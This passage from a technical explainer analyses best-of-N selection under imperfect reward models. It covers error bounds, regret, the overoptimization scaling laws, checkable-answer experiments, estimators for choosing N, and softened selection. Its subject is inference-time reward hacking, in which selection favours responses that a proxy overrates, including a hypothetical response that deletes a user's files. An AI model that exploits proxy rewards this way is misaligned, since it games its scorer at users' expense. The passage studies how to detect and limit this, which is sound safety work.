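μc + σc·√(2 ln N) = μw + σw·√(2 ln N)

where μ is a mean, σ is a standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. Solving for N gives the turnover:

N* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads are 1 and 1.3, N* is about 259. The estimate is sensitive to the spreads. Changing 1.3 to 1.2 raises it to about 268,000, and changing 1.3 to 1.5 lowers it to 7.

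N* is not the best N. If half of all draws are correct, numerical integration for the case with spreads of 1 and 1.3 gives these accuracies:

| N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 100 | 259 | 2,750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 68% | 71% | 68% | 64% | 51% |

Accuracy peaks near N = 16, well below N*, and falls back to its starting level only after a few thousand draws. Yano and colleagues report that N* agreed well with the best N in their simulations, but here the two differ by more than a factor of ten. One reason is that √(2 ln N) overstates the maximum of a few hundred normal draws. A more basic reason is that accuracy starts to fall while the correct answers are still ahead.

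On a scale where incorrect answers average 0 and correct answers average 1, an answer that scores 2.45 has a 73% probability of being correct, the highest for any score. Above 2.45 the probability falls, and an answer that scores more than 4.65 is more likely to be wrong than right. Increasing N raises the winning score towards 2.45 and then past it, so the selected answer first becomes more likely to be correct and then less likely.

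### Slower progress even when selection works

An imperfect scorer also slows the improvement even when accuracy tends to 1. With an exact oracle, the failure rate (1 − p)^N shrinks exponentially in N. An imperfect scorer can fail even when many of the N answers are correct, because one incorrect answer may score higher than all of them.

Suppose scores are normal and the correct answers' scores have r times the spread of the incorrect ones', with r above 1. The best correct answer scores about σc·√(2 ln N), where σc is the standard deviation of the correct answers' scores. A single incorrect answer scores higher than that with probability roughly N^(−r²), and there are about N chances of this, so the failure rate falls roughly as N^(1−r²). If r = 1.3, the rate falls roughly as N^(−0.69), and ten times as many draws cut failures by a factor of about five. The formula in Yano and colleagues'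 main text gives N^(−2(r−1)), or N^(−0.6), because it uses the extreme-value approximation. They note that the precise exponent is different but the law is still polynomial.

If the rewards of correct and incorrect draws have equal spreads, the failure rate falls more slowly than any inverse power of N. When half the draws are correct and the mean rewards differ by one standard deviation, best-of-100 fails about 6% of the time and best-of-10,000 still fails about 1.6% of the time. With an exact oracle, best-of-100 would fail once in 2^100 tries.

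When the reward is a test suite with false positives, correct and incorrect programs can tie for the top score. Suppose a fraction p of programs are correct and all of them pass, along with a fraction f of the incorrect ones. If ties are broken at random, accuracy rises with each extra draw, and its gap to the limit p/(p + (1 − p)f) shrinks exponentially. If 10% of programs are correct and 5% of the incorrect ones pass, the limit is 69%. A stricter test would raise this limit by lowering f.

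### How selection multiplies a small average error

The examples so far assume that we know where the errors are. Usually we know at most an average error, measured on ordinary responses from the proposal. We can then use the density ratio to work out the worst case.

Let the error of a response be the absolute difference between its proxy reward and its true reward. The average error after selection equals the average error under the proposal, with each response weighted by its density ratio. Since no ratio exceeds N, selection multiplies the average error by at most N.

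The reward overrates response E by 5 and has no error on the other responses. E makes up one response in a hundred, so the average error before selection is 0.05. After selection, the average error is 0.197 at N = 4, where the limit is 0.20, and 0.74 at N = 16, where the limit is 0.80. These averages are close to the limit because all of the error belongs to the response that selection favours most.

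The same argument works for the *pairwise error*, the probability that the proxy and the true reward disagree about which of two fresh draws is better. A tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half a disagreement. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* proves that the true win rate of best-of-N differs from its win rate on the proxy by at most N times the pairwise error. In the example with E, the pairwise error is 0.0198, so at N = 16 the bound is 0.32, while the actual difference is 0.14.

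If we know the mean *squared* error instead, the multiplier is smaller. Write ε for the root of the mean squared error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error after selection is at most ε times the root of the mean squared density ratio. The mean squared ratio is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, or N²/(2N − 1) for continuous rewards, so the error after selection is at most

ε·√(N²/(2N − 1)), which is never more than ε·√N

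Squaring gives large errors more weight, so a given ε restricts rare, large errors more. In the example with E, ε is 0.5. At N = 100, the actual error is 3.17, compared with a limit of 3.54 from the squared errors and 5 from the plain average.

In general, the √N multiplier can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Suppose one response has probability 1/N, and the scorer overrates it by h, just enough to rank it first. Then ε is h/√N. Best-of-N returns this response about 63% of the time, so it loses about 0.63h on average, which equals 0.63·ε·√N.

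All of these bounds assume the worst possible placement of the error. The noisy scorer with equal variances has a pairwise error of 0.25, so the win-rate bound is already useless at N = 4, even though selection with that scorer never does harm. For a typical reward model, the bounds are much more useful for explaining why a large N is dangerous than for predicting the result.

How much risk is worth taking also depends on how much selection can still raise the proxy reward. Hsu and colleagues combine this gain and the multiplied error in a single bound. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and crowd near the top, with a mean of 0.9. In their model of the tail, best-of-4 already has a mean score of 0.999, so further draws multiply the error and gain almost nothing. If high scores are rare and the mean is 0.1, best-of-4 reaches only 0.20 and best-of-100 reaches 0.43, so stronger selection may be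 worth its risk. Their warning about "heavy" tails therefore concerns scores that crowd near the maximum, not the rare, extreme errors that Kwa and colleagues warn about.

### Coverage and regret

A small N avoids exploits but may also miss good responses. To measure this shortfall, Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N with a *comparator*, which is any distribution of responses one would like to match. The *regret* is the comparator's mean true reward minus that of best-of-N.

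Their *coverage coefficient*, C, is the comparator's average density ratio relative to the proposal. A comparator that always gives response D has C = 1/0.09 = 11.1, because the proposal gives D 9% of the time. A high C means that the proposal rarely produces what the comparator favours. (Despite the name, a higher coefficient means worse coverage.)

If rewards lie between 0 and R, and N is at least somewhat larger than C, the regret of best-of-N is at most about

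R·C/N + ε·√N

leaving out constants and a logarithm. The first term is the cost of not having found a good enough response, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the multiplied error, and it increases with N.

The best N balances the two terms. If R = C = 1 and ε = 0.001, both terms are 0.01 at N = 100, which is close to the best trade-off. In general, the best N grows as ε^(−2/3), and the regret at that N is proportional to ε^(2/3).

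Huang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on regret for every method that can only sample from the proposal and look up scores and probabilities. For each such method, some combination of proxy and true reward makes the regret at least √C·ε/4, which is proportional to ε. They prove that best-of-N cannot guarantee anything better than ε^(2/3) for any choice of N. With ε = 0.001 and constants set aside, that is ten times the lower limit. Another method that they propose reaches the limit, up to a constant.

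Best-of-N falls short because N sets both how widely it searches and how strongly it favors high scores. Finding a rare good response takes many samples, but drawing more samples also makes rare overrated responses more likely to appear. A method with a separate setting for how far to trust high scores can search widely without favoring every overrated response it finds.

The gap closes under a stricter condition that uses the comparator's largest density ratio, C∞, instead of its average one. When N is at least C∞, the first term of the regret becomes R·exp(−N/C∞), which shrinks much faster than 1/N. Choosing N a little above C∞ then gives a regret proportional to √C∞·ε, apart from a logarithmic factor, and this matches the lower limit in its dependence on ε.

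Whether the stricter condition is reasonable depends on the comparator. If the comparator always answers correctly and keeps the proposal's relative proportions among correct answers, every correct answer has the same ratio, 1/p, so C and C∞ are equal. But if a comparator raises one response's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand and otherwise follows the proposal, its average ratio, C, is about 2 and its largest, C∞, is 1,000. Huang and colleagues expect large gaps like this to be common for language models, which makes the guarantee under the stricter condition much weaker in practice.

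### The dispute over whether best-of-N is optimal

In March 2026, Ved Sriraman and Adam Block reached a more favourable verdict in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. Block is also one of the authors of the earlier analysis. The new one keeps the same kind of access to the model but changes how it measures both the proxy and the result:

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
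|---|---|---|
| Error of the proxy | Mean squared error, ε² | Pairwise error, e |
| Measure of success | Expected true reward | True win rate |
| Growth of the error term | ε·√N | e·N, times a logarithm |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Suboptimal in general | Optimal up to a logarithm |

Sriraman and Block object to squared error because it depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the selection unchanged but can greatly increase the squared error. They also point out that most reward models are trained on pairwise choices, so it isn't clear that a true numerical reward exists.

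They measure coverage as the share of the comparator's probability that stays out of reach when no response may become more than M times as likely as it is under the proposal. If the comparator always gives D, which has probability 9% under the proposal, a cap of M = 4 allows D at most 36%, so 64% is out of reach. A cap of 11.1 or more leaves nothing out of reach. Ignoring logarithms, the win-rate regret of best-of-N is at most about N·e plus the share out of reach at M = N.

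They then show that no method can do much better. Suppose a set of responses with total probability e is truly better than its scores suggest. The pairwise error is at most e, but the scores give a method no basis for favouring that set, which the comparator does favour. Regret is therefore at least about the smallest value, over all M, of M·e plus the share out of reach at M. Best-of-N with N close to the M that gives this minimum has nearly the lowest regret possible. Even with a perfect scorer, every method needs roughly M draws to match a comparator that makes some responses M times as likely.

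The two results are compatible. A small squared error constrains the size of the scores, and a method can use that constraint to limit the damage from exploits. Best-of-N doesn't use it, because it ignores the sizes. A small pairwise error doesn't constrain the sizes, so best-of-N loses nothing by ignoring them. Best-of-N is optimal in the second setting partly because every method has so little information there.

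A reward can have a small pairwise error and a large squared error, or the reverse. The doubled scores are an example of the first, with a pairwise error of zero. Sriraman and Block construct an example of the second, in which many responses have almost the same quality. Tiny errors then scramble their order, so the pairwise error is large even though the squared error is close to zero.

The choice of measure matters most when a few responses could be disastrous. Suppose E has a true quality of −1,000 instead of 0 because it deletes the user's files. E was already the worst response, so the pairwise error stays at 2% and the true win rate of best-of-16 stays at 79%. But the mean quality falls from −8 for a single draw to −145 for best-of-16. Sriraman and Block themselves prove that a small pairwise error cannot guarantee a good expected reward when rewards are unbounded.

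Win rate and pairwise error therefore suit uses such as drafting text or chatting, where people compare answers and no bad answer does much more harm than another. For an agent that runs commands, or advice that could injure someone, expected reward is the better measure, and the squared error has to include the severity of the harm. This is difficult because an average over ordinary responses may include none of the rare responses that cause severe harm.

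The win-rate guarantee also weakens when the opponent is a different model, as in benchmarks that compare answers with those of a strong reference system. The error term is multiplied by L, the largest density ratio between the opponent and the proposal. Two language models can assign very different probabilities to a long text, so L can be enormous and the guarantee may be of little use for such a benchmark.

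The two analyses agree on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. The win rate is then half the expected reward plus a constant, and in both analyses, best-of-N is close to optimal when N is well chosen.

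## Detecting a fall in true reward and choosing N

The N at which true reward starts to fall depends on the errors among the scorer's highest scores. These errors are seldom known in advance, so finding that N usually requires measuring the true reward of selected responses at many values of N.

### The founding experiment

Detecting a small fall in true reward takes many human ratings, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost by replacing human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. They defined its score as the true reward and labeled the higher-scoring response in each of 100,000 pairs as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons.

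A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters then wrote responses, a proxy selected among them, and the gold model judged the winners. As N grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gain over an unselected response, and α and β are fitted constants. The curve's slope is α − 2βd, so R peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out as the peak.

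The next table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and the usual formula for the KL divergence.

| N | 4 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.80 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 2.43 | 3.16 |
| Gain in gold score | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at N = 147 but doesn't disappear until N is about 24 million, because d grows so slowly with N. The curve is also flat near its peak, so any N from about 30 to about 1,080 gives at least 95% of the maximum gain. With a curve like this one, a rough estimate of the best N is good enough, and the low end of the range is the sensible choice because it requires fewer samples.

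Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. They then tested its predictions by running best-of-N up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula extrapolated well. This is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

The two constants changed smoothly with proxy size, so the law can also predict the peak for an untested size. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell later and less. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. When a 6-billion-parameter model generated the responses instead, selection improved the gold score less, but the score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

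"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports finding no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. Fitting α and β for a new scorer therefore requires true rewards, measured at values of N large enough for the true-reward curve to bend.

### The limits of a synthetic judge

The gold model is also a reward model and has its own errors. In an online discussion of the paper, Leo Gao distinguished three gaps between a reward model and what people want. A reward model can fail on responses unlike those it trained on, it can fit its training data imperfectly, and the data can misrepresent what people intended. The experiment leaves out the third gap, which he thought was plausibly most of the difficulty.

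One of the paper's examples of the problem uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" as its prompt and a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| N | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score falls and then recovers, so scores for a single prompt don't always follow the smooth average curve. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, even though the sponge is the right answer. A person judging the same four answers would see quality peak at N = 10.

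The proxies and the gold model were also variants of GPT-3, and any errors they share count as true reward in this setup, so the fall could be larger when people judge the samples. The formula can't hold at every N, because it predicts that the gold score eventually falls without limit, which is impossible for a bounded measure such as accuracy.

### Evidence from problems with checkable answers

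Tasks with exact answers don't need a synthetic judge. Yano and colleagues used problems in mathematics, formal proofs and programming, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model that answered it. They scored the responses with six leading open reward models and simulated best-of-N by repeatedly drawing N responses from each set of 10,000.

The table gives the mean score of correct and incorrect answers in four cases, with standard deviations in brackets.

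| Problems and answering model | Reward model | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | Skywork-V2, 8B | 6.4 (1.5) | 2.5 (2.7) |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | RAMO, 8B | −2.8 (0.7) | −4.0 (1.2) |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | Skywork-V2, 4B | 17 (5.9) | 11 (4.7) |
| MATH, Pythia-12B | Skywork-V2, Qwen3-8B | −0.8 (4.4) | −5.2 (4.5) |

In all 18 cases that the paper summarises this way, correct answers had the higher mean score, and in 16 of them incorrect answers had the larger standard deviation. If scores were normally distributed, accuracy in those 16 cases would rise at first and eventually fall as N grew. But the standard deviation also depends on low scores. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores of incorrect answers stretched further down than up with all six reward models. Some of the larger standard deviation therefore comes from very low scores, which best-of-N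 never selects, so these figures alone are weaker evidence of an eventual fall in accuracy than they appear.

The simulations measure accuracy directly. The "falling" rows cover only cases in which the paper found reward hacking.

| Reward model and cases | N = 32 | N = 256 | N = 2,048 | N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 1.7B, all | 32.6% | 35.1% | 36.6% | 37.3% |
| Skywork-V2, 1.7B, falling | 15.8% | 16.3% | 13.3% | 3.7% |
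| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, all | 31.5% | 33.0% | 34.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, falling | 19.0% | 18.0% | 14.7% | 5.7% |

Average accuracy keeps rising while accuracy on some problems collapses, so an average can hide serious damage. The size of the collapse calls for some caution for two reasons. The rows include problems chosen because selection failed on them. Also, at N = 8,192 most samples include the highest-scoring of the 10,000 responses, so the last column depends heavily on whether that one response is correct.

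Schweisthal and colleagues also found a fall in average accuracy. Three small models each generated 512 responses to each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, and OASST-RM-2.1, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, selected among them. The mean proxy score of the selected response rose with N, while accuracy peaked and then declined. The table shows the change in accuracy between N = 1 and N = 256, in percentage points, with a newer reward model for comparison.

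| Model writing the answers | OASST-RM-2.1 | Skywork-V2, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

A better scorer that was barely bigger made a large difference. The answering model also mattered. With OASST, N = 256 was past the peak for Gemma but still better than no selection, while for Qwen the best tested value was N = 1. This goes against the earlier finding, based on only two sizes, that the peak hardly moves with the size of the answering model. Anyone who replaces the answering model should choose N again, even if the scorer stays the same.

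Other results suggest that such falls are uncommon at moderate N. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 65 combinations of task, answering model and learned reward model, with 32 responses per prompt. Clear falls were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a second experiment, with four reward models and 256 answers to each mathematics problem, there was no clear fall when the reward model saw both the question and the answer.

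One reward model did fail when it saw only the answer. Its accuracy peaked at N = 4 instead of N = 64, then dropped 6.0 percentage points by N = 256. When the researchers hid the question but kept the usual conversation format, the drop was too small to distinguish from noise. The unfamiliar format seems to have done more harm than the missing information, and a formatting mistake in a real system could have the same effect.

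### Why the proxy score cannot settle the question

The mean proxy score of the winner cannot fall as N grows, because adding a candidate never lowers the highest score. A rising proxy curve is therefore not evidence that selection is improving true reward.

In the five-response example, best-of-100 is an excellent choice if E's quality matches its proxy score of 5, but worse than no selection if E's quality is 0. The proxy scores are the same in both cases, so we can't distinguish the cases from those scores alone. Choosing N therefore requires either some true rewards or an assumption about how proxy scores relate to them.

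### Estimating the value of every N from one pool

With true rewards available, the procedure is simple:

1. Take prompts typical of the intended use, draw M responses to each and score them all with the proxy.
2. Obtain true rewards for some or all of the responses, for example from human experts, known answers or a stricter test suite.
3. Use the same pool to estimate the mean true reward of best-of-N for every N up to M.
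4. Compare each estimate with the one for N = 1.

The third step uses a *pooled estimator*, which averages the winner's true reward over every possible subset of N responses. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* credits it to Nakano and colleagues. The subset count is the same one that estimates the selected distribution. Sort the pool by proxy score and consider the response ranked j from the bottom. It wins a subset if the other N − 1 members all come from the j − 1 responses below it, so its weight is

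C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For M = 8 and N = 4, the top five weights are 35, 20, 10, 4 and 1 out of 70, and the bottom three responses get no weight.

Suppose the eight responses, from highest proxy score to lowest, are wrong, right, right, right, wrong, wrong, right and wrong. At N = 4, the estimated accuracy is (20 + 10 + 4)/70, or 0.49.

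| N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0 |

On this prompt, selection helps at N = 2 but is harmful by N = 4. One prompt is far too little evidence for choosing N, so the user first averages the estimates over many prompts.

For M = 512 and N = 256, the number of subsets has about 150 digits, so *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) cancels common factors and calculates each weight as a product of ordinary fractions.

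Labeling the whole pool isn't always necessary. At N = 16, the bottom three quarters of a large pool have a combined weight of only 1%, so labels in the top quarter matter most. For the comparison with N = 1, however, a random sample from the whole pool is better, because every response has equal weight.

The score that picked the winner can't also serve as the true reward, because a response that wins under a noisy judge has usually had some luck, and its winning score overstates its quality. Shah and Li (2026) show in *Holdout Best-of-N* that one fresh score for the winner gives an unbiased estimate of the judge's average score for it. In the earlier example where quality and noise have equal variance, the winner of best-of-100 has an average winning score of 3.55, but a fresh score averages 1.77, which equals its average true quality. Like averaging repeated scores, a fresh score corrects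 only random noise, so it still overrates E.

### Reading the curve

Gui, Shao and colleagues relate the curve of true reward against N to the curve of mean true reward against proxy-score rank. If mean true reward never falls as rank rises, true reward never falls as N rises. If it rises with rank to a single peak and then declines, the curve against N has at most one peak. In general, the curve against N has no more turning points than the curve against rank.

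If there is only one peak, the user can stop increasing N when the next draw no longer raises the estimated value. This rule needs accurate estimates, since a small random dip can make it look as if the peak has passed. Gui, Shao and colleagues therefore choose a limit on N with one part of the data and test it on another.

N should also be no larger than the pool, even if the curve rises steadily. Suppose true reward lies between 0 and 1 and a scorer fails only on the 0.01% of responses it scores highest. A pool of 256 responses will usually contain none of these. The failure can change the mean true reward by at most 0.025 at N = 256, but by as much as 0.63 at N = 10,000.

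### Using one true reward per prompt

Sometimes the true reward is known for only one response to each prompt. A company might know whether a customer accepted the answer they received, but not whether they would have accepted the alternatives. For such data, Schweisthal and colleagues propose a *doubly robust estimator*, which combines predicted rewards with a correction based on the known true rewards.

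For each prompt, the user draws a pool of further responses and scores them with the proxy, without labelling them. A separate model predicts the true reward of every response. The first part of the estimate is the mean predicted reward of the best-of-N winner, computed with the subset weights. The second part corrects the prediction using the labelled response:

correction = density ratio × (true reward − predicted reward)

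As before, the user can estimate the density ratio by counting how many responses in the pool score lower.

For example, let N = 4 and suppose the labelled response scores higher than 90% of the pool. Its density ratio is about 4 × 0.9³ = 2.92. If its predicted reward is 0.7 but the response is wrong, the correction is 2.92 × (0 − 0.7) = −2.04. Adding this to the winner's predicted reward of 0.8 gives −1.24, which is impossible as an accuracy. The result for one prompt is meaningless by itself, but the average over many prompts is an unbiased estimate of the accuracy of best-of-4.

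Such estimators get this name because they work if either the predictions or the density ratios are right. Here the estimated ratios are right on average by construction, so poor predictions don't bias the result. Good predictions make the corrections smaller and the estimate more precise.

The method has two requirements that records from a live product may not meet. The labelled response must be a random draw from the same model that best-of-N will use, so records from an older version can't be used. The stored rewards must also measure the quality the user wants, but a customer may accept a wrong answer.

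At large N, most labelled responses would almost never be selected, so few prompts provide much information. In the GSM8K experiments at N = 256, 3,973 prompts with one label each gave about as much information as 25 equally weighted observations. For Qwen with the OASST reward model, the average 95% confidence interval was 22.5 percentage points wide, while the loss from selection was 1.5 points. Even so, the intervals at this N were too narrow, and contained the true value in 75–90% of repetitions across the six combinations of answering model and reward model.

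### Two rules for choosing N

*Value Maximization* picks the N with the highest estimated true reward. With enough data, it finds the best N among those tested. With less data, it tends to pick an N whose estimate is too high by chance, which is the same problem best-of-N has with a noisy scorer.

*Safe Improvement* estimates how much each N improves on N = 1, with a lower confidence bound on the improvement. It picks the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. The bounds hold for all the tested values at once, so they remain valid when the user picks among them. With enough data, the chosen N is worse than N = 1 at most 5% of the time.

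Schweisthal and colleagues tested both rules on nine values of N, from 1 to 256. They repeated the test 100 times with different labelled responses. The table shows the mean change in accuracy compared with N = 1, in percentage points, and the share of repetitions in which the chosen N reduced average accuracy.

| Answering model and reward model | Value Maximization: change | Harm rate | Safe Improvement: change | Harm rate |
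|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, OASST | −0.82 | 73% | −0.19 | 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, OASST | −0.09 | 53% | −0.05 | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Skywork | +2.91 | 0% | +2.23 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | +15.07 | 0% | +14.12 | 0% |

Safe Improvement prevents most of the harm from the weaker reward model and gives up some of the gain from the stronger one. Its harm rate still exceeds the 5% target because the confidence intervals are unreliable at the largest N. When the researchers also allowed N = 512, the harm rate for Qwen with OASST rose from 14% to 33%. Leaving very large values of N off the list is therefore safer when the user has few labels.

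The harm rate counts a tiny loss the same as a large one. For Qwen with OASST, choosing N from the predicted rewards alone was harmful in every repetition, but the average loss was only 0.28 points, smaller than the loss from Value Maximization with the doubly robust estimate. The harm rate is also based on an average over prompts, so an N that passes the test can still make the answers to some prompts worse.

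If every response in the pool is labeled with its true reward, the pooled estimator is simpler and much less noisy. HedgeTune uses full labels like these, and it also sets the strength of softer selection rules.

### Stopping early without labels

Yano and colleagues propose an early-stopping method that uses only proxy scores. After at least 32 draws for a prompt, it fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores. In place of labels, it assumes that the component with the higher mean represents the correct answers and the other represents the incorrect ones. If the lower-mean component has the larger spread, the method calculates the turnover point N* described in the previous section and stops once it has drawn at least N* responses.

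Suppose the higher part has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the lower part has a mean of 0. If the lower part's standard deviation is 1.8, N* is 23, so the method stops at its minimum of 32 draws. If that standard deviation is 1.5, N* is about 2,980. A small error in the fitted spread can change the stopping point a hundredfold, and 32 scores give only a rough estimate of the spread.

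The next table shows the results for a planned N of 8,192.

| Reward model | All cases, no stop | All cases, early stop | Falling cases, no stop | Falling cases, early stop | Draws saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The method saves more than a quarter of the draws with almost no loss in average accuracy, but it prevents only part of the fall. In the cases with a fall, using N = 32 gave 15.8% and 19.0%, far better than the early stop.

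The assumption can fail in two ways. If incorrect answers have both the higher mean and the larger spread, the method mislabels the two parts and never stops, even though accuracy keeps falling. If incorrect answers have the higher mean but the smaller spread, it may stop just before accuracy would have recovered. Incorrect answers had the higher mean in 11.1% of the cases, but the second pattern, where stopping does harm, occurred in only 1.4%.

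Yano and colleagues suggest stopping only when the means differ by at least 1. This reduces the harmful cases to 0.4%, but it also reduces the cases in which stopping could help from 70.8% to 57.2%. However, a difference of 1 is relatively larger for some reward models than for others. It's most of the gap between correct and incorrect answers for RAMO on GSM8K, but only a quarter of the gap for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Qwen3.

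The two parts might not correspond to correctness. If a reward model gives long answers higher scores, the two parts could be long and short answers, and the method would treat the long ones as correct. The scores alone can't show this, so it's worth checking the method on some labelled prompts before relying on it.

### Warning signs

An auditor with a small budget for labels should spend much of it on high-scoring responses. A good average ranking accuracy is only partly reassuring, since in one of the simulations by Gui, Shao and colleagues a scorer with 83% accuracy still made selection harmful. On real reward scores, though, their measure of the top ranks was only about as good as ranking accuracy at predicting where a limit on N would help. The two checks are therefore best used together, along with these signs:

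- True reward declines towards the top of the proxy ranking. In the experiment that left out the question, the top 1% of answers were correct 3.1 percentage points less often than average. With the question included, they were correct 5.4 points more often. A fall can begin while the top 1% is still above average, so the auditor should also compare it with the top 5% or 10%.
- Incorrect responses become more common as the score threshold rises. This is more informative than a large standard deviation, which low scores can cause.
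- The winner gets a much lower score when the judge scores it again, which points to random noise.
- The winners are much longer than typical responses, or share some other feature that the scorer is known to overrate.
- Accuracy falls on one type of task, such as code generation, while the overall average rises.
- The estimated best N is the largest value tested, or depends on a handful of labelled responses.
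- The answering model, the reward model or the input format has changed since someone last chose N.

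## Weakening the selection to limit the effect of reward errors

A small N limits the harm from an imperfect reward but can miss rare good responses. Several methods instead draw many candidates and favour the top scorers less strongly. The responses A to E are a convenient test for these methods because E has the top score but is worthless. On this test, best-of-N reaches its highest mean quality, 3.25, at N = 12 and falls to 1.46 at N = 100.

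### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N draws N candidates, then picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(r_i/λ), where r_i is its score. Suppose four candidates score 2, 3, 3 and 5. With λ = 1, the method returns the top scorer 76% of the time and the lowest scorer 4% of the time. With λ = 5, it returns them 35% and 19% of the time. The method approaches ordinary best-of-N as λ approaches 0, and approaches a single draw from the proposal as λ grows without limit, because the choice among candidates becomes uniform.

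Some papers write the exponent as λr or βr instead of r/λ, so that a large value means strong selection. In either notation, the parameter's effect depends on the scale of the scores. With r/λ, doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ, so a λ tuned for one reward model is unlikely to suit another.

For a fixed λ, the selected distribution approaches the tilted distribution as N grows. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence between the two is at most log(1 + V/N), where V is the variance of exp(r/λ) divided by the square of its mean. For A to E with λ = 1, V is 2.13, so the divergence is at most 0.12 nats at N = 16 and 0.02 at N = 100. The mean reward approaches that of the tilted distribution at a similar rate, and is at most 9% below it at N = 100.

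A small λ requires far more candidates because the tilted distribution puts most of its probability on a few top responses, which the method can return only if they are among the candidates. For rewards between 0 and 1, the general bound is about 1.4/N nats at λ = 0.5 but 5,500/N at λ = 0.1.

Aminian and colleagues bound the distance from the proposal. If the rewards span a range R, the KL divergence of soft best-of-N from the proposal is at most

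log(N / (1 + (N − 1)·exp(−R/λ)))

This bound on the KL divergence never exceeds R/λ, however large N becomes. With R = 1 and λ = 0.5, the limit is 2 nats, while best-of-100 can reach 3.62 nats. As λ approaches 0, the bound becomes log N, which is slightly looser than the usual formula for best-of-N.

Their regret bound compares the method with always returning a truly best response:

√ε·(√Cp + √Ct) + R·√(2·log(1 + (Cp − 1)/N)) + λ·log Ct

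Here Cp is 1 divided by the proposal's probability of the responses that the proxy scores highest, and Ct is the same for the truly best responses. ε is an average of the squared reward error that gives large errors more weight as λ falls. At λ = 0 it equals the largest squared error of any response. Lowering λ therefore increases the first term, but it shrinks the last. Plain best-of-N has the better bound when the reward is exact, since ε is then zero, but some λ above 0 can give a better bound when the reward has errors.

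A better upper bound doesn't prove the method is better, and this one can be very loose. For plain best-of-N on A to E, the first term alone is 67, although no reward exceeds 5. Aminian and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which OLMo-2 1B answered adversarial prompts and a language model judged the answers. With the weaker of two reward models, quality fell at large N, but it fell less when the selection was softened.

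Using a smaller N is sometimes a better response to an overrated output than softening the selection. With many candidates, soft best-of-N reaches a mean quality of at most 2.74 on A to E, at a λ of about 0.85. This is much better than best-of-100 but worse than best-of-12. At this λ, soft best-of-N multiplies E's probability by a factor 3.2 times as large as D's, compared with only 1.7 times as large for best-of-12.

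### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose a method that makes N random. Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with the result. For continuous rewards, its density ratio at rank u is

(1 + μu)·exp(−μ(1 − u))

At the top rank, the ratio is μ + 1, the average number of draws. Low-ranking responses keep more of their probability than under best-of-N because the method sometimes draws only a few candidates. With an average of 16 draws, a median-ranked response is about ten times as likely as under best-of-16, but only 0.005 times as likely as under the proposal.

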